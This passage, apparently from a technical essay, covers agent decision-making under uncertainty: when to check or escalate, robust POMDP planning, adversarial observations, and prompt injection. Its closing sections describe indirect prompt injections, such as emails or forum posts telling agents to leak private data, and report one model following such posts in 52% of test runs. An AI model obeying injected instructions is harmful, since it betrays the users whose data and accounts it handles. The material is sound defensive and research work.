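Making an action reversible can be worth more than checking. Suppose the agent in the deletion example could move the database to archive storage, which also frees the disk. Archiving reduces the gain from 10 to 8, but if the backup is incomplete, the agent loses 20 by copying the database back, instead of 1,000. With no message from the tool, archiving has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. Deleting after two independent "complete" messages has an expected value of 5, before subtracting anything for the queries.

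An agent should usually leave a step it can't undo until last, so that it can use reports from the other steps to decide whether to go ahead. But waiting can also do harm, for example if the disk is about to fill up. Earlier reports also become stale while the agent waits, so it should make the most important check immediately before the irreversible step.

### When no affordable check is good enough

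Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that remembers a customer's shipping address from 60 days ago. Whether the agent should confirm the address depends on what it is about to send. Suppose, with invented figures, that the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, that a check costs 1 and is right 90% of the time, and that declining to ship costs 10. The expected costs are then:

| Loss if the parcel goes to the wrong address | Ship without checking | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
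|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Ship |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 | 10 | Check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 10 | Decline |

In the middle row, the check costs 1. It fails to catch a wrong address on 1% of all parcels, which adds an expected loss of 1. It also rejects 18% of parcels, and declining those adds 1.8.

In the last row, the address still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong after the check confirms it, so shipping has an expected loss of about 12. The agent should then decline whatever the check finds, so checking would only add a cost. With these figures, the agent should ship without checking if the loss from an error is below about 31, check if it is between 31 and 720, and decline without checking if it is above 720.

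Wang and colleagues prove more generally that as the loss from an error increases, the best choice can change from proceeding to checking and then to declining without a check. For any imperfect check, the agent should decline immediately if the loss is large enough. But in this example, a perfect check that cost less than 9 would be worth making at any higher loss.

*Escalating* means passing the decision to someone with better information or more authority. An agent can assess this option the same way it assesses a check. If a person could confirm the address with 99% accuracy at a cost of 3, the expected cost in the last row would fall to 5.1, so the agent should ask.

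When neither checking nor escalating is worthwhile, the best fallback is an action that is acceptable in every state the agent still considers possible, such as taking Ashland when Western Avenue might be blocked. Doing nothing is not always safe. For example, leaving the old data in place could let the disk fill up and stop the database from working, so the agent has to include that risk in the comparison.

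An agent that always declined to act would do no harm and need no checks, so developers can't judge caution by harm alone. Wang and colleagues therefore also reported how often their agents acted and completed their tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, an agent that never checked took a harmful action in 19% of the cases the researchers could assess and completed 35.5% of its tasks. When it checked everything, those figures fell to 6.3% and 11%. With a simplified AMV-Guard, they were 7.9% and 28%.

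An agent can also run out of time before it reaches either of Wald's thresholds. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* sets a maximum number of rounds, typically six or eight. If the debate reaches the limit, the program returns the best answer so far and labels it unfinished. Without the label, the recipient could mistake it for an answer that passed the test.

### Whether language models check at the right times

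In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models make these decisions well. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with fallible partners and makes three decisions in sequence, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or take over the work. The prompt specifies the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point. They ran each of seven models once on every scenario.

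In 74 of the scenarios, the model could begin by paying to test one of two partners. Testing was worth the price in 42 of them. Six of the seven models repeatedly bought tests in the other 32, including Claude Sonnet 5 in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Another test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

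Some models also skipped useful tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped them in 8 of the 42 cases where testing was worthwhile, and Qwen3.8 27B in 5. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the others overall, making the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

Sonnet readily bought tests, but it didn't take an opportunity to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, it had to plan a route using advice from two advisers. Reserving both routes had a slightly lower immediate cost than relying on one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860), but it would reveal only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was right, which reduced the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet and Haiku each reserved both routes.

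Chu and Huang found 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off. Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14 of them, Haiku in all 15 and Sol in none. Seven of the 15 had a matching version in which the model could buy the information through an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought it every time. A developer who saw only the audit versions might conclude that Sonnet was good at deciding when to gather information.

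The unnecessary tests often cost little. The one that cost 0.30 raised the expected total cost from 10.01 to 10.26. The prompts also gave the models accurate probabilities, which agents with real tools usually lack. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang even calculated the correct belief for the model after each report. Haiku then corrected six of its eight earlier errors but made five new ones.

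## Plans that survive wrong error rates

Chu and Huang gave their models correct probabilities, but a deployed agent often works from wrong ones, for example because a camera has drifted out of calibration. Wrong probabilities can do harm even when nobody is attacking the agent. According to *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025), the best policy for one POMDP may perform badly on a slightly different one.

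### The tiger agent's margin for error

Suppose a designer believes that listening is 85% accurate and programs the agent to open a door once one side leads by k reports. The earlier formulas give the value of a single round when the true accuracy q replaces 0.85 and 2q − 1 replaces 0.7. The break-even accuracy in the table is the q at which this value is zero.

| Lead before opening | Value if accuracy is 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | Break-even accuracy |
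|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −4.2 | −10.5 | 0.793 |
| 3 | +5.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | −4.4 | 0.744 |
| 4 | +4.2 | +3.0 | +0.9 | −2.9 | 0.736 |
| 5 | +2.8 | +1.6 | −0.4 | −3.7 | 0.758 |

With a lead of two, the agent's expected gain falls to zero if accuracy is 79.3% instead of 85%. Its chance of opening the tiger's door rises only from 3.0% to 6.4%, but the reward for each such mistake is 110 lower than for finding the treasure.

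In the game that restarts after every door, waiting for a lead of three instead of two gives up about 9% of the reward if listening is 85% accurate. If listening is only 80% accurate, waiting for a lead of three earns 0.59 per step, compared with 0.15 for a lead of two.

Waiting for a lead larger than three is not worthwhile. A lead of four lowers the break-even point by less than one percentage point and reduces the value at the design accuracy by 1.0. Requiring a lead of five makes the plan less tolerant of error than requiring three, because a less accurate source takes longer to produce such a lead and every listen reduces the agent's reward.

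### Planning for a set of error rates

A *robust POMDP* replaces the single observation model with a set of models, for example every accuracy between 75% and 85%. The transition probabilities can also vary within a set. The planner looks for the policy whose worst result over the set is best:

robust value = max over policies π of [ min over models Z in the set of V(π, Z) ].

If the true model is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least this value. Among the four rules in the table, a lead of four is the robust choice for accuracies from 75% to 85%, and it guarantees an average of 0.9 per round.

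The set can also be a short list. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about how to model the conservation of an endangered bird. Each expert supplies a POMDP, and the planner needs one policy that does well in all of them. The experts have to measure rewards on the same scale, because an expert who uses larger numbers could bias the policy.

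An agent facing such a list may do better by choosing at random, which never helps in an ordinary POMDP. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with two possible starting states. One action earns 1 only from the first state, and another earns 1 only from the second, so an agent that always picks the same one is guaranteed nothing. Tossing a coin between them guarantees an average of 0.5. Tossing a coin between two other actions, neither of which is best from either state, raises the guarantee to 0.75.

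With n models, the agent never needs to randomize over more than n fixed policies. Brice and colleagues use this to prove that planning a fixed number of steps ahead is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single known POMDP.

### Errors that stay fixed and errors that change

Researchers often describe the worst case as an imaginary opponent, called "nature", that picks the error rates to hurt the agent. They differ on when nature has to choose. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. In the *sticky* reading, nature chooses once, as when a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability. In the *non-sticky* reading, nature can choose again at every step, as when the wind changes during the flight. A backup tool with the wrong program version fits the sticky reading, and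 one that fails when the network is busy fits the non-sticky reading better.

The sticky and non-sticky readings give the same value if the agent can see the state and the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. The agent then needs no memory, and nature gains nothing by changing its choice. With partial observability, the agent acts on its history, so nature can gain by changing its choice. In one example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ under the sticky reading and 65½ under the non-sticky one.

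Whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing can matter even more. In another of their examples, the guaranteed value is 150 if nature chooses first and 30 if it chooses after seeing the action. Two robust planners can therefore give very different guarantees for the same ranges of probabilities.

### How much error a given plan can stand

Robust planning requires the designer to specify the set of possible models in advance, but designers often have a finished policy and no good idea of how wrong the model might be. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start from the policy instead and ask how far the observation model can deviate before the policy's value drops by more than an acceptable amount. They call this the *Policy Observation Robustness Problem*.

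They measure the deviation with a single number, δ. If δ is 0.05, the probability of every report, for every action and state, may differ from the designer's figure by up to 0.05, provided that the probabilities still sum to 1. For an acceptable loss Δ, the problem is to find

the largest δ such that V(Z₀) − V(Z) ≤ Δ for every model Z within δ of Z₀,

where Z₀ is the designer's model.

Checking every δ separately would be hopeless, but the worst-case value is monotonic in δ. Every model within 0.05 of the designer's is also within 0.10, so increasing δ gives nature more options and removes none. The worst case can only get worse or stay the same. If a policy fails the test at one δ, it fails at every larger one, and the search can proceed by *bisection*:

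1. Test δ = 1. If the policy passes, return 1.
2. Otherwise, set the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to 1.
3. Test the midpoint. If the policy passes, make the midpoint the new lower limit. If it fails, make it the new upper limit.
4. Repeat step 3 until the limits are close enough, then return the lower one, which has passed.

Each test halves the interval, so 24 halvings are enough to locate the answer to within the 10⁻⁷ that Kraske and colleagues usually used.

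The hard part is the test, which has to find the worst model within δ. Kraske and colleagues represent the policy as a finite-state controller, the kind of plan graph that Kaelbling and colleagues drew for the tiger problem. In the non-sticky variant, the error rates could in principle differ after every possible history. Kraske and colleagues prove that letting them differ between histories that lead to the same node doesn't make the worst case any worse, since the agent behaves identically after all of those histories. The test can then treat each node separately, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

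In the sticky variant, an action must have the same error rates at every node that uses it, so the test can't treat the nodes separately. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for this variant unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The time needed is at most exponential in the number of uncertain probabilities. For a six-step tiger policy, the non-sticky calculation took 0.013 seconds, while the sticky one ran out of memory.

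The faster calculation, which assumes non-sticky errors, is still useful when errors are sticky. Any pattern of errors possible in the sticky case is also possible in the non-sticky case, so the δ calculated for non-sticky errors is never too large for sticky ones. In the tiger problem, the two variants give almost identical answers because a wrong report hurts the agent whatever the current lead.

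Both calculations confirm that the tiger policy is fragile. A deviation of 0.0031 can reduce its value by 5%, and one of 0.0469 can reduce it by 85%. If the design accuracy is 85%, these correspond to true accuracies of 84.7% and 80.3%. By contrast, in a version of RockSample, where a robot checks which rocks are worth collecting, it takes a deviation of 0.14 to reduce the policy's value by 5%, and even the worst possible sensor reduces it by only 35%.

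A case study by Kraske and colleagues shows when the sticky and non-sticky answers differ. A rover can drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer route around it. It can cross the sand if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and otherwise gets stuck. Crossing earns a reward of 1, going around earns 0.9 and getting stuck earns 0. The four types of sand are equally likely. The rover measures grain size, then texture, each with 99% accuracy, and crosses if the two readings match a passable type. Its expected reward is 0.94.

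Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should go round, and nature can change each accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Nature lowers the accuracy of the size measurement to 89%. Also lowering the accuracy of the texture measurement can hurt or help the rover. A wrong texture reading sends it into the sand if it measured the size correctly, but cancels the size error and sends it round if it measured the size wrongly.

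In the sticky variant, the texture measurement must be equally accurate whether the size reading was correct or wrong, and the rover gets stuck in this sand 19.6% of the time. In the non-sticky variant, nature can make the texture reading 89% accurate after a correct size reading and leave it 99% accurate after a wrong one. The rover then gets stuck 20.7% of the time. Over all four types of sand, its worst-case reward is 0.852 in the sticky variant and 0.847 in the non-sticky one. If the designer accepts a 10% loss of value, the largest tolerable δ is 0.1078 for sticky errors and 0.1006 for non-sticky ones.

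Kraske and colleagues also compare two policies for inspecting factory parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each accepts about one failing part in 100 when its machine works as specified, but the policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerates much larger errors. A designer who checked performance only under the assumed model would miss this difference.

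The method can't test a policy against reports that the designer's model rules out, because nature can only change the probabilities of reports that already have some chance of occurring in the model. If the model treats a sensor as perfect, each state allows only one report, so nature has nothing to change and the policy passes even at δ = 1. The designer therefore has to give every false report worth considering a small positive probability before running the analysis.

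### Searching for a robust policy

Kraske and colleagues evaluate a policy that already exists. To find a better one, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, alternate between planning and looking for the plan's weak points:

1. Pick one POMDP from the set and compute a finite-state controller for it.
2. Calculate the controller's worst-case performance over the whole set, and find a POMDP in the set that is especially bad for it.
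3. Compute a new controller for that POMDP, and repeat from step 2.
4. Stop when the worst-case performance reaches a target or the time runs out, and keep the best controller found.

Their implementation trains a neural network to imitate a policy for the current POMDP, then extracts a controller from the network. This lets them calculate a guaranteed bound on the worst case instead of estimating it from simulations. The calculation allows error rates to vary with the controller's memory, so the bound can be pessimistic if the real rates are fixed.

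In a simulated aircraft problem, the agent had to avoid a collision without knowing exactly how responsive the pilot was or how likely the other aircraft was to change direction. Each probability could range from 0.6 to 0.8. Over 20 runs, the median worst-case cost was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the better of two versions of an established method. No policy could do better than 94.2, the cost for an agent that can see the full state.

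The gain did not appear in every game. In a pursuit game called Evade, policies trained without regard to the uncertainty could do just as well. In another game, Intercept, the established method did best when it used a small memory. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the cause could be their training policy, QMDP, which assigns no value to gathering information, and Intercept depends on doing so. The iterative method can also settle on a policy that small changes don't improve, even though a better one exists, and the neural network doesn't guarantee that each new controller improves on the last.

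### Limiting the number of lies

A designer who doesn't trust any range of probabilities may still be able to assume a maximum number of false reports. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently proposed a game based on this idea. One player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other must find it with yes-or-no questions. *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014) quotes Ulam asking how many questions are necessary if the first player may lie once or twice.

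Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of a million candidates if every answer is true, because each answer can halve the candidates and a million is just under 2²⁰. If one answer may be a lie, asking every question twice, and a third time when the two answers disagree, takes up to 41 questions. Pelc showed that the minimum is 25, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) derives this result more simply.

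Counting the possible answer sequences shows that 24 questions are not enough. With q questions, each number has q + 1 possible sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could occur. To identify every number, the questioner needs at least 1,000,000 × (q + 1) sequences, but only 2^q are available. This limits 24 questions to at most about 671,000 numbers, and 25 questions to at most about 1.29 million.

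A simple method in *Efficient Online Algorithmic Strategies for Several Two-Player Games* (2013) needs 26 questions:

1. Ask the 20 questions that would identify the number if every answer were true.
2. Ask whether the number is the one these answers indicate. If the answer is "yes", it must be true. A false "yes" would mean that one of the first 20 answers was also false, which would make two lies.
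3. If the answer is "no", the other player has already used the lie, either in the first 20 answers or just now. This leaves 21 candidates, and five more questions, all with true answers, are enough to find the right one.

The questioner saves effort by checking the conclusion instead of every answer. With this method, an agent should also discard a candidate only when the answers contradicting it outnumber the permitted lies. In the Wumpus game, a false report that there was no stench, followed by a true one elsewhere, left the planner with no possible states. If the agent allowed for one false report, it would keep all four states and know that one of the two reports was false, so the next report would have to be true.

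This guarantee holds however the errors arise, as long as their number stays within the limit. If each answer is independently false 1% of the time, 25 answers contain more than one error about 2.6% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, this rises to 36%. A persistent error can break the limit sooner, because each repeat of the question counts as another error. The limit therefore needs some basis in the system itself, such as a design in which only one component can fail at a time.

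### Averaging or guarding against the worst

A Bayesian planner assigns a probability to each possible model and maximizes the average result. Brice and colleagues object that averaging under an arbitrary prior can hide poor performance in one of the models. In the deletion example, suppose a wrong deletion loses 1,000 and the backup tool's false-alarm rate is either 5% or 20%. If the agent deletes whenever the tool returns "complete", it gains 4 per occasion on average at the lower rate and loses 11 at the higher one.

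If the developer gives the lower rate a probability of 80%, the average is +1 and the agent should delete the database, but at 70% the average is −0.5 and the agent should leave it alone. Few developers could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other. A worst-case planner leaves the database alone in both cases, which gives up an average of only 1 per occasion even if the 80% is right.

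Caution can sacrifice much more reward. Suppose listening in the tiger problem is either 85% or 70% accurate and the agent may refuse to play. Every rule in the table loses at 70%, so a planner that chooses among these rules based on the worst case refuses to play. It refuses even if the chance of 70% accuracy is one in a thousand, giving up an average reward of about 5 per round. Allowing error rates to change at every step can make the planner even more cautious, which Brice and colleagues warn is unnecessary if the true model stays fixed.

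Bovy and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that guarding against the worst of several models is equivalent to planning with a prior chosen by an opponent. In the deletion example, the opponent's prior puts all its probability on a 20% false-alarm rate. A worst-case planner therefore has to judge which models to include instead of how likely each one is, and including one implausible model can determine the outcome.

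A compromise is to minimize the largest *regret*, the difference between what a policy earns and what the best available policy would have earned under the same model. If listening could be either 85% or 70% accurate, refusing to play has a regret of 5.2 at 85%, and a lead of three has a regret of 4.4 at 70%. A lead of four has a regret of 1.0 at 85% and 2.9 at 70%, so its largest regret is the smallest of any option in the table. This rule needs no prior, but its result still depends on which accuracies the designer includes.

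Averaging is easiest to justify when the designer has data behind the prior and the agent will make many small decisions, because the agent can revise its probabilities as results come in. It has no such chance with an irreversible deletion, so the worst case deserves more weight there. A designer who prefers to average can still calculate how much error the chosen policy tolerates. In the tiger problem, a designer who chooses a lead of three but can't rule out that the source's accuracy is below 74% should test the source further before letting the agent play.

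## Observations chosen by an adversary

Robust planning tests a plan against an imagined opponent to find its weak points. Some agents have real opponents, who can control what appears in an email, on a web page or in a sensor's output. An attacker's false reports differ from noise because the attacker chooses each one for its effect on the plan and can change tactics when the designer changes the plan.

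### The tiger rule under attack

The rule of listening until one side leads by two reports is worth about +4.0 per round when listening is 85% accurate. If someone who doesn't look at the lead replaces each report, with probability 0.1, with one that points to the wrong door, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and the rule's value falls to −2.6. The agent can recover part of the loss by waiting for a lead of three, which raises the value to +1.6.

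Suppose an attacker controls the whole channel in one round out of ten and leaves the other nine alone. In the attacked rounds, the agent hears two reports for the wrong side, opens the tiger's door and scores −102. Its average score is 0.9 × 4.0 − 0.1 × 102, or about −6.6. This attacker falsifies about 8% of all reports but does more damage than the one who falsifies 10% at random. Listening again in an attacked round doesn't help, because the next report is false too.

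| Lead before opening | No attacker | 10% of reports falsified at random | Whole channel controlled in 10% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4.0 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| 3 | +5.2 | +1.6 | −5.7 |
| 4 | +4.2 | +1.6 | −6.6 |
| 5 | +2.8 | +0.3 | −7.9 |

An attacker who can follow the lead does even better. Against the rule that requires a lead of two, this attacker waits until an honest error has put the wrong side one report ahead, then supplies the second report. The attacker falsifies one report in about 17% of rounds, or 7.5% of all reports, and the value falls to −11.2. If the designer switches to a lead of three, the attacker waits for the same kind of error and supplies two false reports. The value then falls to −13.0, with fewer than 10% of reports falsified.

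A second source that the attacker doesn't control is much more useful than a longer lead. Suppose the attacker controls the whole channel in one round out of ten. The lead-of-two rule is then worth −6.6. Its value rises to +1.9 if the agent checks a separate source once before opening a door and leaves both doors closed when the result contradicts its choice. This assumes that the second source is also 85% accurate and that querying it subtracts 1 from the agent's reward.

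### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, modeled this situation formally as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, ⟨S, A, B, R, p, γ⟩. S, A, R and γ are the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, as in a POMDP, and p gives the transition probabilities. The new part, B, gives for each true state s the set B(s) of states that the attacker can make the agent observe. The agent chooses its action based on the false observation, but the next state depends on the true state and that action.

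B(s) is usually a set of states close to the true one, such as positions within a sensor's margin of error. Without some limit, the problem becomes trivial because the observations need not carry any information. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a speed limit sign. A driving agent may not detect that someone has changed the number, so the set includes the altered sign. If someone made the sign look like a stop sign, the agent might easily recognize the fake, and the set would then exclude it.

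If the agent's policy π is fixed, its value against the strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σ over a of π(a | o) × Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) ].

The attacker picks the observation o that leads to the worst action for the true state s.

In a POMDP, each report has a fixed probability in each state. Here the probabilities depend on the policy, because the attacker responds to it. If a designer deploys the best policy for one pattern of attack, the attacker can switch to another. A robust POMDP fits this problem better, but it limits how often each false report can occur. B(s) limits only which false reports are possible, so the attacker can send any of them every time.

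Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a three-state example. The policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward with one, because the attacker can make every action wrong. A random policy does worse in ordinary conditions but still earns some reward under attack, because it ignores the observations. Zhang and colleagues prove that a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one, as it can when an agent plans for several possible models, and that there may be no policy that is best from every state. The designer may therefore have to give up value in some states to protect others. Both results concern policies that react only to the latest observation.

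Their practical remedy is to train the policy so that similar observations lead to similar action probabilities. The loss from an attack is then at most

2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities within B).

With γ = 0.95, a largest reward of 1 and a change of 0.01, the bound is 7.6 out of a possible total of 20. With a change of 0.05, the bound is 38, which exceeds the possible total and so guarantees nothing. The method therefore works best against small disturbances. It is also unsuitable where two similar observations, such as "complete" and "not complete", require opposite actions.

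### Acting on the worst state that fits the report

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, combine a cautious choice of action with a belief about the true state. The agent learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. At each step it does the following:

1. It lists the states it could have reached from its previous belief, given its last action.
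2. It receives a report and keeps only the listed states that lie within a distance ε of the reported one, where ε is the most the attacker can shift an observation.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest Q among the remaining states, and takes the action for which this lowest value is highest.

The agent's belief is a set of possible states, as in the contingent planners, but a false report doesn't remove the true state from the set as long as the attacker stays within the limit ε. The agent doesn't need to know how the attacker chooses reports.

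The new method was tested in a grid world where the agent looks for gold and must avoid a bomb. A standard learning agent scored an average of 156.5 without an attack and −35.9 against a strong attacker that had learned which false positions to report. Under the same attack, an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method averaged −67.8, and one trained with the new method averaged 177.2. Each average covers only ten episodes, and the new method was less reliable against another attack, where its average was 114 and the standard deviation was just as large.

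Sun and Zheng also tried the two ideas separately against one of the attacks. Caution alone scored −71, the belief alone scored 45.7, and the combination scored 176. An agent that considers every state near the reported one prepares for dangers that its recent movements have already ruled out.

For video games, where each observation is an image, Sun and Zheng replaced the belief with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from images. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method lost almost every point under large disturbances, while the new agents scored between about 18 and 21. But the attackers could only add noise to pixels, which hardly ever produces an image that looks like a real game screen. A clean but false screen would be harder to filter out. Sun and Zheng also leave open whether an attacker could exploit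 the belief.

An agent that is fooled less often can still lose more from an attack. Belaire and colleagues compared several defences in a simulated highway, where every agent scores about 22 without an attack. With one earlier defence, only 5% of attempted attacks changed the agent's action, but its score fell to 4.2. One of their own agents changed its action in 60% of attempts and still scored 20.1. Their training reduces *regret*, here the value lost because of the attack, so the agent learns to avoid situations where a false observation would matter much. A car trained this way might leave more room around other vehicles, so that a wrong distance reading is less likely to cause a crash. The comparison covers only six to eight attempted attacks per agent.

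### Choosing which sensor to falsify

Attackers usually have limited access too, and have to choose which reports to change. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025), in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, study the attacker's choice. A robot follows a known finite-state controller, and before the robot starts, the attacker can replace some observations with others. Each replacement uses part of a limited budget, and the attacker tries to maximize the chance that the robot reaches a chosen location.

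In the main example, a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite corner and must avoid a hazard in the central square. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and seven sensors help the robot locate itself. Without interference, it enters the hazard with probability 0.085. If the attacker replaces one sensor's signal with another's, so that the robot turns north too early, the probability rises to 0.720. With two replacements it is 0.861, and with four it is 0.864.

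Almost all the harm therefore comes from the first two changes. Random faults would seldom replace those particular signals with such harmful ones. The falsified signals are also persistent errors, because they stay the same throughout the run. The controller picks its action from the latest signal and a small memory, and never checks whether the signal is plausible given where the robot could be. A belief like Sun and Zheng's could reveal some replacements, though an attacker who knew about it would choose different ones.

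Rahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, so no fast method is known that works for every problem. This isn't reliable protection, because their program found optimal attacks on problems of moderate size, and a real attacker needs only a good attack. The program could also help a designer identify which sensors most need protection.

### Instructions hidden in tool outputs

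In the models discussed so far, a false report can change only what the agent believes. Language-model agents have a further weakness because tool outputs enter the same prompt as the user's instructions. Mostafavi (2026) explains in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that natural language is both data and control logic for these agents. A false message that a backup is complete can lead an agent to take the wrong branch of its plan, while a tool output that contains an instruction can add a new branch.

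An attack of this kind is called an *indirect prompt injection*. Anthropic's system card for the model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on safety tests, gives the example of an agent that has to summarize an email containing hidden instructions to send out private messages. The attack succeeds if the model follows those instructions as if they came from the user. Attackers don't need to know which agents will read the text, because one poisoned web page can affect every agent that visits it.

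Models resist direct attacks, which arrive in the user's messages, better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts and 3.77% of indirect ones.

The security firm Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with government institutes and model developers, and it can be used to compare different companies' models. It has 28 scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause serious harm, such as data theft or an unwanted payment. According to Anthropic, attackers succeed against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 3.1% and 20.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra after 15 attempts. But OpenAI used a larger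 set of attacks, on which Sol's rate was 27.0%, so the figures for Astra and Opus 5 are not comparable.

An attacker's success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against the older Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate for a hundred would be about 99%. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If so, a low average can hide a few weak points, and an attacker who finds one can use it again.

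How often an attack succeeds also depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI gave agents a browser with access to a simulated message board, where posts that appeared to come from other agents contained instructions to disclose private data or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, although a single attack on it in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeds only 3.1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

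### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness as testing the tiger rule against random falsification, because real attackers can study the defence and change their approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority of them.

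Anthropic therefore also tests its models against attackers that refine their methods. These are its results for models that reason at length before acting:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts, Opus 5 | Scenarios broken, Opus 5 | Scenarios broken, Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
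| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding tests, fewer than 1% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. The safeguards for coding and computer use are probes, which are programs that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser tests add a second program that blocks dangerous tool calls.

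Anthropic says its attackers had advantages that real ones usually lack, such as many attempts on a known target. But the coding attacker had trained on earlier models, and one trained on Opus 5 might do better. The result of 0 out of 129 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3% for similar scenarios, and an attacker can look for different ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the result alongside OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

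### Fixing the plan before reading

Training and probes make a model less likely to follow an injected instruction. Other defences restrict what the agent can do if the model does follow one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe several designs of this kind in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. These designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

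The simplest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never returns the results to it. In *plan-then-execute*, the agent decides its sequence of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Another pattern divides the work between a model that plans and a model that reads.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines these ideas with a record of where every value came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice, which is in an email:

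1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in the two values.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin. Any value computed from the email carries the email's label as well.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require the account number to come from the user's saved contacts, or else ask the user to confirm it.

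If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, CaMeL does not carry it out, because the program has no step for forwarding mail and untrusted text cannot add one. The fixed program does not stop an attacker from putting a false account number in the invoice, so the labels are also needed. Even with the labels, an inflated amount payable to the right account would get through unless the policy also limited amounts.

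Tracking labels in this way is called *information-flow control*, and security engineers used it long before there were language models. Microsoft has developed a version for agents called FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as preventing indirect injection deterministically. Ordinary program code enforces the policy, so the guarantee depends on the policy and the labels being right, not on whether the model recognizes an attack.

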